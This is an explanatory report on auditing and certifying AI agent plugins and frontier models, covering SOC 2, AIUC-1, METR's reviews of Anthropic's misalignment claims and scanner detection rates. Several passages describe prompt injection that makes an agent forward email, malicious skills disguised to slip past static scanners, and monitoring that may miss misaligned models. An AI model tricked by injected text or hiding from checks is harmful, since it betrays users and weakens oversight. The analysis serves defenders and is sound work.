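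No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations against Delve. Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed that the programme had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down, as Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. Several customers, including the AI coding company Lovable, announced that they were moving to rivals, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*. These were business decisions and don't establish whether the allegations are true.

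### What the LiteLLM incident adds

One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, an AI gateway, or software that passes a company's requests to many different models. LiteLLM also suffered a malware incident, but that alone does not show that its SOC 2 report was false.

A security incident does not by itself prove that a company's SOC 2 report was wrong, because an auditor's opinion that controls worked does not guarantee that they will stop every attack. A company can follow all its procedures and still fall victim to an attack, for example through third-party software that its product depends on. The attack may also have come through a system outside the report's scope, or after the period the report covered.

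An incident is still some evidence that a report was fabricated. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of reports are fabricated, and that 4% of companies with fabricated reports suffer a malware incident in a year, compared with 2% of companies with genuine reports. An incident would then double the odds that a company's report was fabricated, raising the probability from 10% to about 18%. For stronger evidence, an investigator would have to compare the report with the company's records. If the auditor claimed to have inspected 25 code approvals and the company had none, the report would be false whether or not there had been any malware.

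### The accountants' response

Auditors had noticed the problem before the Delve affair. In *Promises of 'fast and easy'*, an article published in February, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman described suppliers whose reports were identical apart from the client's logo. The article also warned that software companies were pushing audit firms to work faster and more cheaply.

In April, the institute's ethics staff listed arrangements that could threaten an auditor's independence. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) gives examples such as relying on one software company for most clients, letting that company set the fee or deadline, and having to pay it for access to evidence. These concerns fit experimental evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report.

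In May, the AICPA issued new guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other accounting firms' work. Its *Reviewer Alert* (2026) lists the hours spent on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that a reviewer who sees warning signs, such as an unrealistic timetable, may need to compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work.

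A sample of five engagements is enough to catch a firm that copies everything, because any two of its reports would match, but not enough to catch occasional bad work. If 5% of a firm's engagements were fabricated, five chosen at random would all be genuine about 77% of the time. Peer reviews also normally happen only every three years, and they don't cover people who sign reports without a licence, which Pawlicki notes is against state law.

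The institute then proposed new Trust Services Criteria on 28 October 2026. The current criteria were not written with AI agents in mind. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists several AI topics that the draft adds: AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data and the risks of automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the institute approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, although vendors may adopt them earlier. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a separate November proposal on how vendors describe their systems.

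The AI topics would enter as "points of focus", considerations that help a vendor and its auditor decide whether a criterion has been met. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the institute's existing guidance does not require a vendor's controls to address every point. If that stays the same, a vendor could get a clean report under the new criteria without a specific control against prompt manipulation. If the vendor does have such a control, the auditor would examine whether the vendor carries it out, which is different from attacking the plugin to see what happens. The institute is also piloting a separate certification for AI systems with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

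### Signs of a weak report

A buyer can spot many of the problems without being an accountant. Some of the checks below are adapted from advice from the Journal of Accountancy and IANS.

| Warning sign | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|
| The report covers the wrong thing | Whether the system description includes the plugin's server and the category the claim depends on |
| The evidence is thin or old | Whether the report is Type I or Type II, how long the period was and when it ended |
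| The auditor finished implausibly fast | How many days passed between the end of the period and the date of the opinion |
| The text could describe any company | Whether other vendors' reports from the same audit firm have the same risks, controls and mistakes |
| The controls do not fit the vendor | Whether, for example, a company with two employees claims to have a separate internal audit department |
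| The tests consist mostly of questions to staff | How often the auditor inspected records or repeated a procedure, and how large the samples were |
| The auditor may be unqualified or overloaded | The firm's licence, its latest peer review and how many SOC 2 reports it signs each year |
| The auditor depends on the software company | Who introduced the auditor, who set the fee and who wrote the first draft of the tests |

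A firm that does SOC 2 work should have had a System Review, the type of peer review that covers its whole quality control system. An Engagement Review covers simpler work, and the online guide SOC2Auditors advises buyers to question a firm that has had only that type.

The price of a SOC 2 report can be another clue to its quality, although a plugin's buyer may have to ask the vendor what it paid. DeepDelver says Delve lowered its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 while adding a second security standard and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, the testers would have earned $30 an hour.

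Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation, and a careful fraudster could avoid most of them by varying the wording and waiting a few weeks before signing. Inventing records on demand is harder, so the buyer can choose three controls from the report and ask the vendor on a video call to show evidence for them, such as the approval for a particular code change in May. A vendor with a genuine report should be able to find this evidence in a few minutes.

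## Audits designed for AI, and who pays the auditor

A SOC 2 auditor can confirm that a vendor tests its plugin before each release, but would not normally test the plugin by attacking it. Since 2025, vendors have been able to buy AIUC-1, a certificate that involves technical tests of an AI agent as well as a review of paperwork. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents.

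### What AIUC-1 checks

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. As Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, they cover risks that SOC 2 leaves out. One is prompt injection, in which text from a stranger tricks an agent into following the stranger's instructions. Several parties share the work:

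| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with advice from a group of corporate security leaders |
| Approving auditors | AIUC |
| Choosing an auditor | The vendor |
| Collecting evidence and writing the annual audit report | The auditor |
| Technical tests, repeated every quarter | AIUC |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Insuring certified agents | AIUC |

The quarterly tests are an improvement on a yearly report, but agents can change much more often than once a quarter. If a vendor releases a new version every week, AIUC will test about one version in 13. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. Buyers should also look closely at the safety and society controls, because a vendor can meet some of them with documents alone.

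A certificate covers a particular agent and is not evidence about any other. CFO Dive reports that the accounting firm KPMG obtained one for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff to record what they know. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG said that the certificate "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

This makes it unclear what AIUC would test for a plugin. The maker of the email plugin might build a demonstration agent around it and have that agent certified. A buyer who then installed the plugin in its own agent would be using an untested combination.

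### How ISO/IEC 42001 differs

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body checks that it does so. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check each year.

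As with SOC 2, good procedures do not guarantee a safe plugin. A vendor could put an engineer in charge of preventing prompt injection and review progress every quarter, but its plugin might still forward messages to a stranger. Sensiba, an accounting firm, rightly stresses that ISO 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, though it has a commercial reason to say so because it performs AIUC-1 audits.

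One advantage of ISO 42001 over AIUC-1 is that the company checking a vendor answers to an independent accreditation body. Schellman was the first firm that the American accreditation body ANAB approved to certify companies under ISO 42001, and it later became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor. It answers to AIUC for its AIUC-1 work, but for its ISO work it answers to ANAB, which does not sell insurance to the companies involved.

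### One company with several jobs

Zeltser objects first to the vendor's control over the audit's scope. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data to include. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and auditors want repeat business. Vendors who buy Common Criteria evaluations also choose their laboratory, but a national body oversees the laboratories.

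Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC does so many of the jobs itself, from writing the standard to selling the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and often got inflated ratings.

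AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. A good precedent is the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which Chicago fire insurers funded in the 1890s, partly because faulty electrical equipment was costing them money.

The strength of this reply in AIUC's case depends on how much of the risk AIUC carries. Suppose easier tests would attract 100 more vendors and earn AIUC $20,000 from each, or $2 million in total, but each vendor's weaker agent would cost its insurer an extra $50,000 in claims on average. If AIUC insured all 100, it would pay $5 million in extra claims and lose $3 million overall. If it insured only ten, it would pay $500,000 and gain $1.5 million. It would break even at 40 vendors, or at a higher number if it passed some of the losses on to other insurers.

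An insurer also pays only for harm that somebody notices, traces to the agent and can claim for under the policy. A plugin that secretly copied emails for two years might cost AIUC nothing. The insurance is therefore a better safeguard against sudden, visible failures than against secret data theft.

A smaller conflict of interest arises when companies help shape the standard they are audited against. After its agent passed, KPMG announced that it would join the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group of more than 250 security leaders who help shape the standards. This practice is common, and companies that use a standard know where it is impractical, but they also have an interest in a standard they can pass.

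In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute behind SOC 2. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the result as a combination of the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 examinations. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

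This answers part of the objection. A licensed accountant who signs a SOC 2 report must follow independence rules, goes through peer review and can lose the licence, although the allegations about Delve suggest that these protections may fail. A combined examination should also make it harder for a vendor to show buyers a clean report on its offices and servers while leaving out its agent.

But the partnership does not remove AIUC's conflict of interest as long as the company keeps all its other roles. Vendors also have a growing choice of auditors. In November, Sensiba (2026) announced that it had become fully accredited for AIUC-1 assessments. The market needs the added capacity, but having more auditors also gives vendors more chances to find a lenient one.

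### Four levels of assurance

AIUC-1 gives a buyer a certificate but no simple measure of how far the auditor had to trust the vendor. The four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, address this. They apply to developers of frontier AI, meaning models no more than about a year behind the best. The paper's many authors include two people from AIUC and three from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Both organisations could benefit from more auditing.

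| Level | Access and duration | Scope | If the developer is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information, over a fixed period | Mainly a particular system | The auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides, so deception could succeed |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information | Risks across the company as well as in its systems | The auditor relies less on the developer's statements but cannot rule out deception |
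| AAL-3 | Deeper access, using methods that still need development | The relevant systems, processes and risks across the company | The auditor takes still fewer statements on trust |
| AAL-4 | Deep access with continuous checking | The same broad range | The auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter |

AAL-1 matches current best practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, so no outside auditor can currently promise to catch a leading AI company that sets out to deceive it. This is a serious limitation for model buyers, who have much less access than auditors.

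Some of the proposal is unnecessary for a small plugin maker. A three-person company has no large computing clusters to inspect, and an auditor does not need weeks of interviews to understand how it makes decisions.

Other parts carry over easily. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Most of the claims about the email plugin already have such expiry conditions. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own tests and criteria instead of relying on those the company has picked. This matters just as much when the company has only three people.

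Catching deception may even be easier with a small plugin than with a frontier model. The auditor can read all of the plugin's source code, build the package independently and compare its hash with that of the package on sale. If the hashes match, the package on sale contains nothing beyond what the auditor built. To run the same check on a frontier model, the auditor would have to repeat an expensive training run and would probably still get different weights. The plugin's remote server is still difficult to audit, because the vendor could show the auditor one program and run another for customers.

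The main obstacle is cost. A free plugin may earn its author nothing, while even a short audit by two specialists costs thousands of dollars. A marketplace or a group of large buyers would have to pay for the audit.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR has carried out several outside reviews of a frontier developer, including one of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across situations without the company knowing. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low previously.

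Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions.

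The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

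A buyer who read only the headline would learn that METR agreed with Anthropic but would miss the doubts, which matter more for the next model. If Anthropic's methods would give a low risk estimate even when the risk was higher, a pass from those methods has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The buyer would then have to rely on the argument from limited capabilities, which gets weaker with each more capable model. METR published the review on 20 October, seven weeks after its assessment of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

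The terms of METR's work changed considerably over the autumn:

| Published in 2026 | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview, and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit METR's summary |
| 20 October, on misalignment | The internal Risk Report | Could veto or redact |
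| 5 November, on AI-assisted research | The private Risk Report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

More time does not always bring more access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers had internal materials, written answers and staff interviews, which was more access than they had for the October 2026 review.

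Anthropic announced broader access for METR on 15 October. It gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team has, and kept no veto over what they publish, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

The better access seems to have produced a more independent finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But readers cannot easily check the reasoning. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic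 said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

### Is METR independent?

METR did its September evaluation under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose. But a company can also influence its reviewer by controlling access, and METR depends on Anthropic to grant it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants.

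Those ties are a good reason for caution, but the reviews do not seem lenient. An overly friendly reviewer would be unlikely to call the risk report far from adequate, or to raise the possibility that the models had crossed a warning threshold. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access and a bank has no such power over its supervisor.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposes a different protection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own view and notice when an evaluator is too lenient. Cotra accepts that confidentiality will make this imperfect, and the November redactions show how much evidence can be withheld.

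### What happened when Indian factories stopped choosing their auditors

Arguments about an auditor's incentives are hard to test. The best test so far comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial there with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers left about half of the 473 factories under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, the researchers tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy.

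Under the old system, passing an audit was almost no evidence that a factory complied. For one pollutant, fine particles from chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they had passed 52 of every 59 offending factories, or 88%. The likelihood ratio of a pass was therefore at most 1 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.1.

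Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. If that reduction applied equally to particles, the share of offenders that passed would fall from 88% to about 18%, and the ratio could rise to almost 6. Auditors who worked under both systems were also more truthful under the new one, which suggests incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

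The factories then polluted less, apparently because honest audits gave them a reason to. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements had the largest effect. Two conditions that AI audits lack also helped the package work. First, a second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, whereas two honest testers who attack the same email agent may get different results because one thought of a better trick. Second, the law required these factories to be audited, so they could not avoid a strict auditor by refusing to take part.

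The findings should transfer best to checks with a clear answer, such as whether a plugin's scripts contact an undeclared address or whether a server still holds messages after 24 hours. A second auditor could show fairly easily that the first had not done those checks. The findings transfer less well to a claim that a model is aligned, because nobody has a way to measure alignment.

### Which websites wanted a seal

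When certification is voluntary, the companies that apply may differ from those that do not. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. One of the best known came from TRUSTe, which the websites paid.

Edelman compared the lists of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The odds that a site was trustworthy were therefore about 17.5 to 1 with the seal and 39 to 1 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so a careful visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

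A likely explanation is that dubious websites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe's requirements were easy enough for them to meet. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which had a stricter process, were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the promised annual review in more than 1,000 cases, and TRUSTe settled.

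The comparison is imperfect because SiteAdvisor did not measure quite what TRUSTe promised. A site could send spam and still follow its own privacy policy. But visitors who saw the seal probably did not make that distinction, and plugin buyers may not either.

AIUC-1 is much more demanding than TRUSTe's seal, and large customers increasingly ask vendors for such certificates, so honest vendors have good reasons to apply. Edelman's result applies more strongly to cheap badges on plugin marketplaces. If a badge costs $50 and requires only a form, it is worth more to someone planning to steal passwords than to an honest hobbyist.

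### Designing an audit that is hard to game

Suppose a marketplace wanted to audit the 200 plugins with the most sensitive permissions. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that it should assign auditors at random, so that vendors can't choose the most lenient firm. There would need to be enough firms, because with only two, a vendor would still get the more lenient one half the time.

Random assignment also gives each auditor a similar mix of plugins, so their pass rates can be compared. If auditors pass 80% of plugins on average, a typical one has only about a 1% chance of passing 20 in a row, so an auditor that does this deserves a closer look. If vendors chose their own auditors, that auditor could plausibly reply that it had attracted the best clients.

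The marketplace should also set a fixed fee, high enough to cover careful work, and pay it from a common fund so that no vendor can reward a good result or threaten to withhold payment. The money could come from vendors, buyers or the marketplace's own revenue, but hobbyist vendors cannot pay much, buyers would prefer somebody else to pay, and the marketplace makes more money if it lists more plugins. If the marketplace pays, it should not be able to drop an auditor for failing too many plugins.

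Auditors need enough access to choose what they look at. For a plugin, this means access to the source code, the build process, the server's logs and the engineers. Auditors should also test the server through an ordinary customer account opened under another name, so that the vendor can't easily tell when to show them a version made to pass the audit. The vendor can correct factual errors in the draft, but should have no veto over the conclusion.

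A fixed fee also gives auditors a reason to do less work, since they earn the same money either way. Repeat audits weaken that incentive. If a second team redoes a random 20% of audits, an auditor who invents ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. For 200 plugins, this means 40 extra audits, which at $10,000 each would add $400,000 to a bill of $2 million. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for the whole industry, a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

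Finally, the marketplace should publish failed and abandoned audits as well as passes. Otherwise a vendor could stop an audit that was going badly and resubmit the plugin under a new name, hoping for an easier auditor. The marketplace can delay publishing the details of a flaw until the vendor has fixed it. If it must keep something secret for longer, METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a useful minimum, because readers could see that there were redactions and whether the conclusions depended on them.

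AIUC could adopt much of this without waiting for a regulator. It already decides who may audit, so it could also assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund. It could let an organisation with no stake in its insurance business repeat a sample of its quarterly tests, and publish how many agents fail.

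## Choosing how much evidence to require

A $10,000 audit may make sense for a plugin that reads every employee's email, but probably not for one that changes the colours in a slide presentation. Several certification schemes for apps, devices and online services already require stronger evidence for products that could do more harm. They differ in what triggers the stronger check and who decides that a product needs it.

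### How four schemes match evidence to risk

Google uses the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA) to check outside apps that read its users' data. Microsoft has a programme for apps and agents that work with Microsoft 365, its office software. Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme covers internet-connected devices such as home routers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs the STAR programme for cloud and AI services.

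| Scheme | Lower levels | Higher levels | What triggers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASA | AL1: an authorised laboratory tests the app | AL2: the laboratory also tests the servers and data storage behind the app | Access to sensitive data through a server, then factors such as the number of users |
| Microsoft 365 | Publisher Attestation: the developer answers a questionnaire | Certification: analysts review evidence, often including a penetration test | Teams apps need the attestation, and Microsoft recommends certification for apps with more sensitive access |
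| Singapore's labels | Levels 1 and 2: the manufacturer declares that it meets the requirements | Level 3 adds automated software analysis, and level 4 adds penetration testing | Home routers need level 1, and manufacturers of most other devices choose |
| STAR | Level 1: the vendor answers a questionnaire | Level 2: an outside auditor examines the vendor | The vendor chooses |

Google's rule for when to require an assessment is probably the most useful one for a plugin buyer to copy. Google's *Restricted scope verification* defines restricted scopes as permissions that give an app wide access to a user's data. An app that requests one, and can reach the data from or through a third-party server, needs an assessment by a Google-approved assessor at least every 12 months. The developer must also explain why a narrower permission would not be enough. An app that only sends an occasional email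 should not ask for access to the whole mailbox. If the email plugin reads Gmail through its vendor's server, the vendor should already have an assessor's letter to show the buyer.

Google also decides which level an app needs, so a developer cannot pick the easier one. The App Defense Alliance, the industry group behind CASA, says in *Assurance Levels* that apps must meet the same requirements at both levels and only the method of checking differs. Google's *Security Assessment*, which uses an older set of tier numbers, says that an app assessed at tier 3 stays at tier 3 in later years.

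CASA has not always involved a laboratory test. App Defense Alliance's *CASA Tier 2 Process*, which was online in May 2025, allowed developers to scan their own apps and send the results to an assessor, who did not need access to the code. A dishonest developer could have scanned a cleaned-up copy. An assessor's letter would also be weak evidence that a malicious email cannot use prompt injection to make the agent forward messages. Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026) reports that the alliance was still developing its AI assessment in May.

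Microsoft starts with self-attestation. Its questionnaire covers more than 80 factors, but most developers finish it within an hour. Analysts check that the answers are consistent and that the links work, but they don't verify that the answers are true. Certification is much more demanding. An app that connects to services outside Microsoft's control must have had an independent penetration test in the past year, and its developer must report significant changes between annual reviews. Microsoft recommends certification for apps that use Microsoft Graph, the interface to customers' Microsoft 365 data.

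Even a certified app may have had only a light inspection. If a vendor has more than 30 servers and other system parts, Microsoft initially samples four. Suppose a vendor has 200 servers and 10 of them lack security updates. A random sample of four servers would include none of the 10 about 81% of the time. The analysts choose servers of different kinds and can enlarge the sample if they find discrepancies, but they could still easily miss the problem. Microsoft also keeps its pass marks secret, which makes it harder for vendors to aim for the minimum but leaves buyers unsure how many controls a certified app failed. Buyers can often check the evidence themselves, because vendors share it with customers' administrators unless they opt out.

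In Singapore's scheme for labelling connected devices, a higher level sometimes adds requirements without making the check stronger. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025) sets three basic requirements for level 1, such as not giving every device the same default password. Level 2 adds the rest of the mandatory requirements in a European standard. At both levels, a laboratory reviews the manufacturer's documents but does not test the device. At level 3, the laboratory spends three to five working days analysing the software. It confirms that the device has the protections the manufacturer declared only at level 4, where it must also spend at least four days on penetration tests of its own design.

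Singapore plans to raise the minimum cybersecurity label for home routers from level 1 to level 2 by the end of 2027 (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers*, 2026). Routers will then need safer data storage and communications, but the evidence will still be the manufacturer's declaration. Few manufacturers have gone far beyond the minimum. Of the 176 labels issued by July 2022, 148 were at level 1 and 10 were at level 4 (Atlantic Council, 2022). Many of the level 1 labels were for routers, which had to carry a label.

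Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR)* suggests level 1 for low-risk environments and level 2 for medium and high-risk ones, but vendors choose their own level. A vendor that wants to hide problems can therefore call its service low-risk. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* also describes an option for vendors of AI services to have software score their questionnaire. The software examines the vendor's answers, not its AI system, so false answers could score well if they are well written.

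STAR's level 2 for AI builds on a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, so it shares the limits of whichever one the vendor uses. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026) sensibly requires the auditor to submit the ISO certificate, which makes it harder for a vendor to list a forged one.

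### When European law requires an outside assessor

European law mostly lets companies assess their own products. The AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of these rules, as the National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU.

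| Product | Who assesses it | Main rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk AI, for example in employment or education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI for biometrics | The provider if it fully follows recognised European standards, otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |
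| Ordinary software and devices | The manufacturer | 11 December 2027 |
| "Important" products of class I, such as browsers and password managers | The manufacturer if it fully follows recognised European standards, otherwise usually an outside body | 11 December 2027 |
| "Important" products of class II, such as firewalls | An outside body | 11 December 2027 |
| "Critical" products, such as smart cards | An outside body, through a European certification scheme if the Commission requires it | 11 December 2027 |

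Most agent plugins would probably count as ordinary software, so their CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules, would be based on self-attestation. A plugin whose main function is to store passwords would fall under the stricter rules for class I.

The Cyber Resilience Act makes it harder for vendors to game an assessment by leaving out part of the product. If a plugin cannot work without a server that its vendor designed, the server counts as part of the product and must be assessed too. But the Act does not cover free plugins that hobbyists publish outside any business, and these often have the least evidence.

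The AI Act requires a company that builds a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and technical access they will provide. This gives the company a legal reason to insist on evidence. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

### How each check stands up to gaming

A buyer also has to consider how a supplier might try to pass without its component being safe. The four schemes' triggers don't account for this, apart from some unspecified "risk indicators" in CASA. The table rates each type of check against the five ways of doing so.

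| Check | Narrowing the scope | Influencing the checker | Disguising the harm | Detecting the test | Changing after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Weak: the vendor decides what to mention | Weak: the vendor is the checker | Weak: one author declared only file access for a skill that let a stranger control the computer | Weak: there is no test, and the vendor can lie where buyers cannot look | Weak, unless a contract requires notice of changes |
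| Static analysis | Weak: it covers the files but not a remote server | Strong with fixed rules, weaker if a language model can remove findings | Weak: one scanner's detection rate fell from 99% to 10% | Strong: the plugin does not run | Moderate: a new scan takes seconds but does not cover a server |
| Sandbox testing | Moderate: it records contact with a server but not what the server does | Strong if the buyer runs the test | Fairly strong: one detector still caught 84% of disguised skills | Weak: some packages wait for months or check the machine's name | Weak: a new test is slower, and a server can wait until it ends |
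| Independent audit | Weak if the vendor sets the scope, as with SOC 2 and AIUC-1 | Weak if the vendor chooses and pays: auditors in Gujarat passed 88% of offending factories | Fairly strong if the auditor can read and rebuild the code | Moderate if the auditor also tests from an undercover account | Weak: even AIUC-1's technical tests are quarterly |
| Store review | Weak: AIR's harmful instructions were on a linked web page | Moderate: vendors cannot choose the reviewer, but Amazon eventually certified all 234 rule-breaking skills | Weak: Apple approved the Jekyll app | Weak for remote servers, whose owners can wait for approval | Moderate for plugins that the store rescans, weak for remote servers |

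These ratings are rough because some rest on a single case. But no check rates well in every column, and all of them handle changes after approval poorly. Pinning the files helps with any check, but for a plugin with a remote server, the buyer should rely more on the contract and on limiting what the plugin can access.

### What a clean scan does to the risk

Suppose that 1% of the email plugins a company might install are malicious. This rate is plausible, since Zhao and colleagues confirmed that 627 of 66,157 ClawHub skills (0.9%) were malicious, not counting any that their scanner missed.

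Truong-Le and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner in its default settings and their own system, which combines a scan with a sandbox run. If both performed as they did in that test, 10,000 plugins would produce these results:

| Result | Cisco's default scanner | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious plugins that pass | 9 | 15 |
| Harmless plugins that pass | 4,455 | 9,075 |
| Share of passing plugins that are malicious | 0.2% | 0.2% |
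| Malicious plugins flagged | 91 | 85 |
| Harmless plugins flagged | 5,445 | 825 |
| Share of flagged plugins that are malicious | 1.65% | 9.3% |

A pass has a likelihood ratio of about 5.1 for the scanner and 6.1 for the combined system, so a pass from either lowers the estimated risk from 1% to about 0.2%.

A plugin that Cisco's scanner flags is still more than 98% likely to be harmless, so rejecting every flagged plugin would rule out most of the useful ones. A flag from the combined system is a much better reason to investigate. The combined system's final judgement took a median of 109 seconds per skill on eight data-centre processors, not counting the scan or the sandbox run, which is a small burden for a company choosing one email plugin.

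The test included only 80 malicious skills, so the true share that gets past Cisco's scanner could plausibly be from 4% to 17%. Because of that uncertainty alone, the ratio could be between roughly 3 and 10.

More importantly, Truong-Le and colleagues did not test skills designed to evade their system. When Ji and colleagues disguised malicious skills, the best static scanner they tested caught only 10% of them. Even if that scanner had passed every harmless skill, the ratio would have been only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. A pass would have left the risk almost unchanged, at about 0.9%. The two studies used different skills, and the 10% may not apply to Cisco's default scanner, but it shows that a clean scan can be very weak evidence when a supplier has prepared for it.

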